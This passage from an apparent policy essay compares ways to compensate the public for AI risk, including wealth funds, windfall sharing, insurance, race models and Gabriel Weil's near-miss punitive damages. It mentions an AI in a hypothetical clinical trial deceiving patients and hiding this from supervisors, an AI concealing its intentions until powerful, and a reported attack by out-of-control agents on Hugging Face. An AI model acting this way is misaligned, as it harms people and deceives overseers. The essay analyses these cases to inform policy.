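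Anthropic announced its own fund the day before Musk's promise. Subject to its stockholders' approval, it will commit 5 per cent of its shares, and its board may add 2 per cent more each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. After the first such rise, the fund could own 7 per cent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so the value of its holding would have more than doubled. The first 5 per cent resembles an upfront payment and the additions resemble a windfall share. But Anthropic will own the fund and decide how to spend it, so the public receives nothing until Anthropic gives some of the money away. Brady points out that the fund is a company rather than a charity, which leaves Anthropic's leaders free to move the money as they see fit.

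In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. The state would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private wealth. For example, a data centre that needed a quick connection to the electricity grid might owe the public something in return. Because the payment is for public help, it would not obviously cover a dangerous developer that needed no such help.

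Most of these schemes are national, though AI endangers people everywhere. Trump Accounts require a Social Security number, according to the proposed rules in the Federal Register (2026). Sanders's payments would go to people in the United States, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the same $350 billion went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $44 a year. Anthropic's fund is a partial exception, since the company has not said where it would spend the money.

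### Shares that fall with the companies

The Sanders fund would receive its shares upfront, but the public would still have to wait for most of its money, and the amount would depend on how AI companies perform. If the shares lost 90 per cent of their value, the 5 per cent payout would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $100. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear such losses. This is true in the sense that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but people counting on the fund would lose most of their compensation.

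A fund that holds only AI shares is therefore still partly a windfall share. It is better than the Windfall Clause because it can pay out in years of modest success and because people keep whatever they received before a collapse. But after a disaster that ruined the industry, the fund would have almost nothing left for the victims.

The remedy is to sell some of the shares while they are valuable and buy other assets. Alaska and Norway do something similar with oil, putting the revenue into a wide range of investments so that their funds would survive a fall in the oil price. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. A plainer difference is that Sanders's fund would keep its wealth in the industry it came from.

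Seven trillion dollars is about $20,000 for each American. The table shows what that $20,000 would be worth under three outcomes. The odds and returns are invented, and every column is worth $20,000 on average.

| Outcome | Chance | Keep the AI shares | Sell half | Sell them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn a windfall | 25% | $60,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| AI companies disappoint investors | 50% | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
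| A disaster ruins the AI companies | 25% | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Selling everything gives each person $10,000 after a disaster but costs them $30,000 after a windfall. Someone who would be desperate after a disaster should consider that a good trade. A translator who expects AI to take her job might not, because she would need the money after a windfall. Selling half gives her some protection in both outcomes.

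Selling the shares moves the risk to investors who have chosen to bear it, which is better than leaving it with people who never had a choice. The public may also get a good price. If investors think a disaster is very unlikely, they will pay almost as much for the shares as they would if it were impossible, so a public that is more worried can sell the shares for more than it thinks they are worth.

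Nobody could sell $7 trillion of shares in a month without driving the price down. A fund that sold a tenth of its remaining shares every year would still hold about two-thirds of them after four years and a third after ten. Shares in private companies are even harder to sell. Each sale would also reduce the fund's voting power, so Sanders's plan to control the companies conflicts with making the money safe. The government could avoid this conflict by keeping a single "golden share" with veto rights, like the one it got when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, and letting the fund sell the rest.

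Since September, new rules for Trump Accounts have let donors give shares that children must hold for at least five years. In the memo that Crosby and Sims quote, the Treasury explains that donors hope families will feel "a stake in the fate of the corporation". That may be good for the corporation, but a child whose shares start to collapse in the third year can't sell them until the five years are up.

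### What to buy instead

An ordinary index fund is safer than AI shares but less safe than it looks. The Treasury's rules in the Federal Register bar the index funds in Trump Accounts from tracking a single industry but allow funds that track the whole market. The Congressional Research Service finds that a handful of technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of big American companies. If those companies lost 70 per cent of their value and the others lost 35 per cent, the index would fall by about half. Many Americans already own some of the same shares through their pensions. The Information's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic long before any wealth fund exists.

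OpenAI's fund would also buy shares in businesses that use AI, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*. This would spread the risk a little, because a supermarket chain could stay in business after the company that supplied its software failed. It would help less if a disaster led governments to ban the software that all those businesses relied on.

Bonds from several governments, farmland and shares in foreign companies that have little to do with AI would probably still have value if every AI developer went bankrupt. But a disease that halved the world's output would leave governments with far less to tax, and some might default or print money to repay their debts. An attack that destroyed banking records could make it impossible to prove who owned what. Human extinction would make all these assets worthless, along with AI shares.

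### Pricing an unknown risk

Whoever sets an upfront payment has to estimate the risk first, and a mistake is hard to correct. If the woman with 100 faced a 1 per cent chance of disaster, she would need only 1.6 beforehand. If the developer paid her that but the true chance was 10 per cent, she would have received about an eighth of what she needed. Full insurance would have paid her 80 after the loss, regardless of the estimate. Even if the disaster happened, it would not settle which estimate was right, because it could happen under either one.

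Smaller annual payments would help. Developers could pay more when tests revealed new dangers and less when a safety method worked, and children born after the first payment would receive something for the risks they faced. A company could still go bankrupt between payments, but it would already have paid for the risks it had imposed.

People may also spend the money long before anything goes wrong. The woman who received 13.1 was meant to have 33.1 left after the loss. If she spent the payment on a holiday, she has only 20. The developer has compensated her for the risk, since she enjoyed the holiday, but she is as poor as if it had never paid her, and somebody will have to help her.

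A scheme could prevent this by locking the money away, but then anyone who died before the lock ended would never get to spend it. Cash that people can spend immediately therefore suits the risk of extinction. Savings held outside the AI industry would help more in a disaster that most people would survive.

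## How each form of payment affects developers' caution

The compensation people need depends on the chance of disaster, which developers partly control by deciding how long to test a model, how well to guard it and when to release it. A payment can therefore protect people as well as compensate them if it makes caution more profitable, but it could leave them worse off than no payment if it makes caution less profitable.

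### A fast plan and a careful plan

Suppose a developer can follow one of two plans. The fast plan has an 80 per cent chance of earning 100 and otherwise causes a disaster that costs other people 300. The careful plan takes longer and has a 95 per cent chance of earning 80, and otherwise causes the same disaster. The developer earns nothing after a disaster and cares only about its average profit.

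Without any payment, the fast plan is worth 80 to the developer and the careful plan 76, so the developer chooses the fast one. But the fast plan causes other people an average loss of 60, compared with 15 for the careful plan. If the developer's profit and other people's losses count equally, the fast plan is worth 20 and the careful plan 61.

| Payment | Fast plan | Careful plan | Developer's choice |
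|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 76 | Fast |
| Windfall share of 20% of all profit | 64 | 60.8 | Fast |
| Upfront fee of 15 | 65 | 61 | Fast |
| Full liability, with insurance priced to the risk | 20 | 61 | Careful |
| Full liability, but only 10 left after a disaster | 78 | 75.5 | Fast |
| Windfall share of 50% of profit above 80 | 72 | 76 | Careful |

The flat windfall share takes a fifth of the profit from either plan, so the fast plan remains more profitable. A higher flat rate would not change that unless it took all the profit.

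The flat upfront fee has the same weakness, and a large one can leave only reckless developers. At a fee of 78, the careful plan would lose 2 on average, while the fast plan would still earn 2. Charging over 4 more for the fast plan than for the careful one would change developers' choice between them. This is the reason to base fees on risk, as Trout proposes.

Full insurance priced to the risk costs 60 for the fast plan and 15 for the careful one. Each unit of cover adds 0.2 to the cost of the fast plan and 0.05 to the cost of the careful plan, so any cover above about 27 is enough to make the developer choose the careful plan. Cover just above that level would pay victims less than a tenth of their losses, so a policy can make a developer careful while compensating people very badly. The insurer also has to know which plan the developer is following. If it charges 30 for either, the developer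 again does better with the fast plan, by 50 to 46.

Liability does little to make a developer more cautious if it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it would owe. If it has only 10 left after a disaster, it loses 10 whether it owes its victims 300 or 3,000.

A share of profits above 80 does encourage caution if the rate is more than 25 per cent, because only the fast plan earns that much. The Windfall Clause's rising rates could do the same, but only if the brackets start at the right profit levels. If the 50 per cent rate started at 100 instead of 80, neither plan would owe anything.

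This effect also depends on care requiring extra time rather than extra money. Suppose the careful plan also earns 100, but the developer must first spend 20 on safety tests, years before any profit arrives. Without a windfall share, the fast plan has an expected value of 80 and the careful plan 75. If the share depends on a single year's profit, as under the Clause, the developer owes 10 if either plan succeeds, and the expected values fall to 72 and 65.5. The share makes the tests a worse investment because the developer still pays for all of them but keeps less of the profit they protect.

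### How a shared windfall could slow a race

The example has only one developer, so it leaves out the fear of losing to a rival, which is a large part of the reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies take 18 months when they race one another, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

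The companies race partly to win the commercial prize and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing when a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and about 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that sharing the prize and charging for the danger could both matter.

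Bova and colleagues show how sharing the prize might help. In their race model, each firm chooses a level of safety, and the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. They use "enmity" for how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster, so at an enmity of 0.5, losing is half as bad.

If the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader would like to be safer, but its rival could then overtake it.

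Now suppose both firms promise half of any windfall to good causes, and value money given to those causes 80 per cent as much as money they would keep if they won. Losing is less bad for a firm, because half the prize will go to something it cares about. Enmity effectively falls to 0.28, and the winner's safety level rises to 0.72. If the firms promise about 65 per cent, the winner is completely safe. It gives away most of the prize but still gains from the agreement, because without the agreement a disaster would probably have destroyed the prize.

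The result depends on firms caring where the money goes. If they considered donated money worthless, the winner's safety level would stay at 0.4 unless they promised the entire prize. Promising half would then work like the flat 20 per cent share in the first example, which made both plans less profitable without changing which was better.

Bova and colleagues also ask when firms would join a windfall-sharing agreement. In their basic case, two firms don't yet know who is ahead, and without an agreement the chance of disaster averages about 23 per cent. Both firms gain by promising to donate the whole windfall if they value a donated dollar at least about 60 per cent as much as a dollar kept. With more competitors, the race is more dangerous and firms have more to gain from joining.

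Firms could also sign after they learn who is ahead. If the race is still dangerous, some promise benefits everyone as long as firms value a dollar donated at least half as much as a dollar kept. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would only lose money by signing. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms signing early would rarely want to withdraw later, although the leader might ask for easier terms.

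Their agreement takes effect only if every competitor signs. Under a partial agreement, investors may prefer firms that have promised nothing, which would put the more public-spirited firms at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues explain this danger under the heading *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*. Gan likewise finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company.

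### What the race model assumes

One objection to windfall sharing is that it never makes a developer pay for failure. The model by Bova and colleagues does not answer this objection, because it assumes that a single firm wins the whole prize and that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Firms in the model therefore already have a strong reason to fear a disaster, and sharing the windfall only makes it easier for them to act on that fear. If a disaster killed a million strangers but did not reduce the winner's profits, the winner would gain nothing by being safe, whatever share it had promised.

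The model also assumes that firms like a rival's donations as much as their own. Larks disputes this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. A chief executive who owns 10 per cent of a company has a claim to 10 per cent of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, her claim falls to 5 per cent, but she may also get to decide how to spend the donated half, perhaps on her favourite political causes. She might prefer this to the larger claim, and she might hate to see a rival in the same position.

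In the model, if the winner values its own donations as highly as money it keeps and the loser doesn't value them at all, a promise to donate half the windfall raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The winner's safety level then falls from 0.4 to 0.27.

Larks suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying everyone equally in cash. Another commenter pointed out that the original proposal would put the money in a trust outside the developer's control. Larks replied that the criticism was aimed at how firms seemed likely to carry out the idea. That criticism applies better to Anthropic's new fund, whose spending the company will direct, than to equal payments to the public.

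Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares prize-sharing and liability in a single model. Two players race to launch an AI system, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever launched it, so the harm doesn't affect either player's decision to launch first.

Suppose launching costs 10, the system is safe half the time, and a disaster would cost each player 100. A player with no rival would wait until the prize was worth 120. A player in a race launches once it is worth 20, even though it expects a net loss. For the two players together, launching is worthwhile only when the prize reaches 220. Tan calculates that they would wait until that point if whoever launched an unsafe system was liable for 200, or if the loser of the race received about 45 per cent of the prize.

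Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to give the developer that loses the race a share of the windfall. But the Windfall Clause pays the public, and a payment of $49 to everyone on Earth would do little to make up for a company's loss of a trillion-dollar market. Sharing the windfall among developers would slow the race more but leave less money for the people they put at risk. To slow the race and also compensate the public, a scheme needs either to share a very large part of the windfall or to fund causes that rival developers value almost as much as their own profits.

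Tan's form of liability avoids some of the problems with damages. A developer would hand over a deposit before launching a system and lose the money if the launch went ahead without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In the first example, losing a deposit of 5 for following the fast plan would be enough to make the careful plan better for the developer, by 76 to 75. Because the charge doesn't depend on a disaster happening, it can discourage even risks that nobody would survive. The scheme relies on inspectors being able to tell which systems are safe.

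Other economists are more hopeful that developers will hold back without being charged. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Because a disaster would end both firms' profits, they can slow down together when the danger is high, but they race when it is low. Tan's players, by contrast, decide whether to launch at the end of a race, when they expect a rival to go ahead anyway. A flat share of profits would not change what Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, since it would reduce every payoff by the same proportion. The firms would find it easier to slow down if they had to bear some of society's losses.

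### Damages for near misses

Ordinary damages come too late for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes charging developers for such disasters before they happen, through punitive damages in near misses. A near miss here is an accident that the developer can afford to pay for but that suggests its AI could have caused a catastrophe.

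In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients. A jury decides that releasing the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

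In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the average harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, which is $2 billion in the example. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total payable harm someone could have expected from the system beforehand. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all payable harms.

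The last fraction is meant to give developers a reason to prevent large accidents as well as small ones. The developer should pay little in punitive damages for the trial patients' injuries if a cheap filter would have protected them without making the system otherwise less dangerous. It should pay much more if protecting them would have required a system that didn't deceive its supervisors.

The $2 billion award equals the risk the developer created only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the injuries had only a one in ten chance of happening, the award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of that risk. The formula corrects for this by raising the total award to $20 billion, because the expected payable harm would be $1 million instead of $10 million. But Weil also suggests measuring *C*ₜ by the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

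Near-miss damages could make the careful plan more profitable in the first example. Suppose the fast plan leads to a near miss but no disaster in 40 per cent of all outcomes, and the careful plan does so in 10 per cent. Damages of 20 for each near miss would make the careful plan better, by 74 to 72. To charge the developer for all the harm it causes on average, the damages would have to be 150, which is more than it earns. If near misses are rare, the damages for each one must be larger, so a developer can be judgment-proof against these damages too.

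Each trial patient would receive about 200 times her loss, while everyone else exposed to the catastrophe would receive nothing. Weil's main aim is to make developers careful, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses putting part of the damages into a fund for AI safety. A government could instead divide the $2 billion among eight billion people. Each would get 25 cents, which equals the average expected loss per person from a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss. Unlike a windfall share, this payment would not depend on the developer making a fortune.

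### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. The constitutional right to due process also makes courts reluctant to award many times the plaintiff's actual loss. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that did not happen. He thinks state courts could change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

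Trout adds that accidents linked to the risk of catastrophe may be hard to find, and that different juries would probably reach very different estimates of that risk. A developer might then find it safer to spend on good lawyers than good engineers. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. Expert witnesses could learn from the failure which dangers to look for, but he wants the jury to use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand.

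Trout's objection about noise seems stronger for individual cases than for the policy as a whole. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety cares about the average award, and an insurer can spread the cost of a few extreme ones. But if the estimates have little to do with the danger, damages become more like a flat charge for having accidents.

The most serious problem is that a dangerous system might never have a small accident first. An AI system that could hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would give courts nothing to punish beforehand. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warnings, and that it could encourage them to eliminate the warnings without reducing the underlying danger. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as a system's dangerous capabilities increase, so that they would face some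 cost before any accident.

Damages also don't cover some of the danger of racing. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible, although its decision made the accident more likely. A shared windfall might reduce the pressure to rush if the developers cared enough about where the money went.

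### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 release from the Rhode Island General Assembly quotes Weil in favour of two bills that adopt the simpler half of his proposal, liability without proof of negligence. The bills would make developers liable for harm to people who were not using their systems. In March 2025 a committee recommended holding the Senate bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

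A new version was introduced in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make developers liable, however careful they had been, when an AI system did something that would count as negligence, another civil wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer would not be liable if a user caused the harm deliberately or carelessly, or if the system had met the standard expected of a human doing the same job. The bill does not provide for punitive damages for near misses or require insurance. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee.

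Weil described his full proposal, including punitive damages, in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026) for the day that bill was introduced. A Michigan bill would use punitive damages for a different purpose, allowing them when chatbots capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, are available to children (Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several U.S. senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly to deter cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

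One such attack may already have given the courts a near miss to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public-interest law group has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to stop them (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Compensatory damages would ordinarily depend on the harm the attack did, but under Weil's rules a jury would also have to estimate how likely OpenAI's conduct was to cause a catastrophe.
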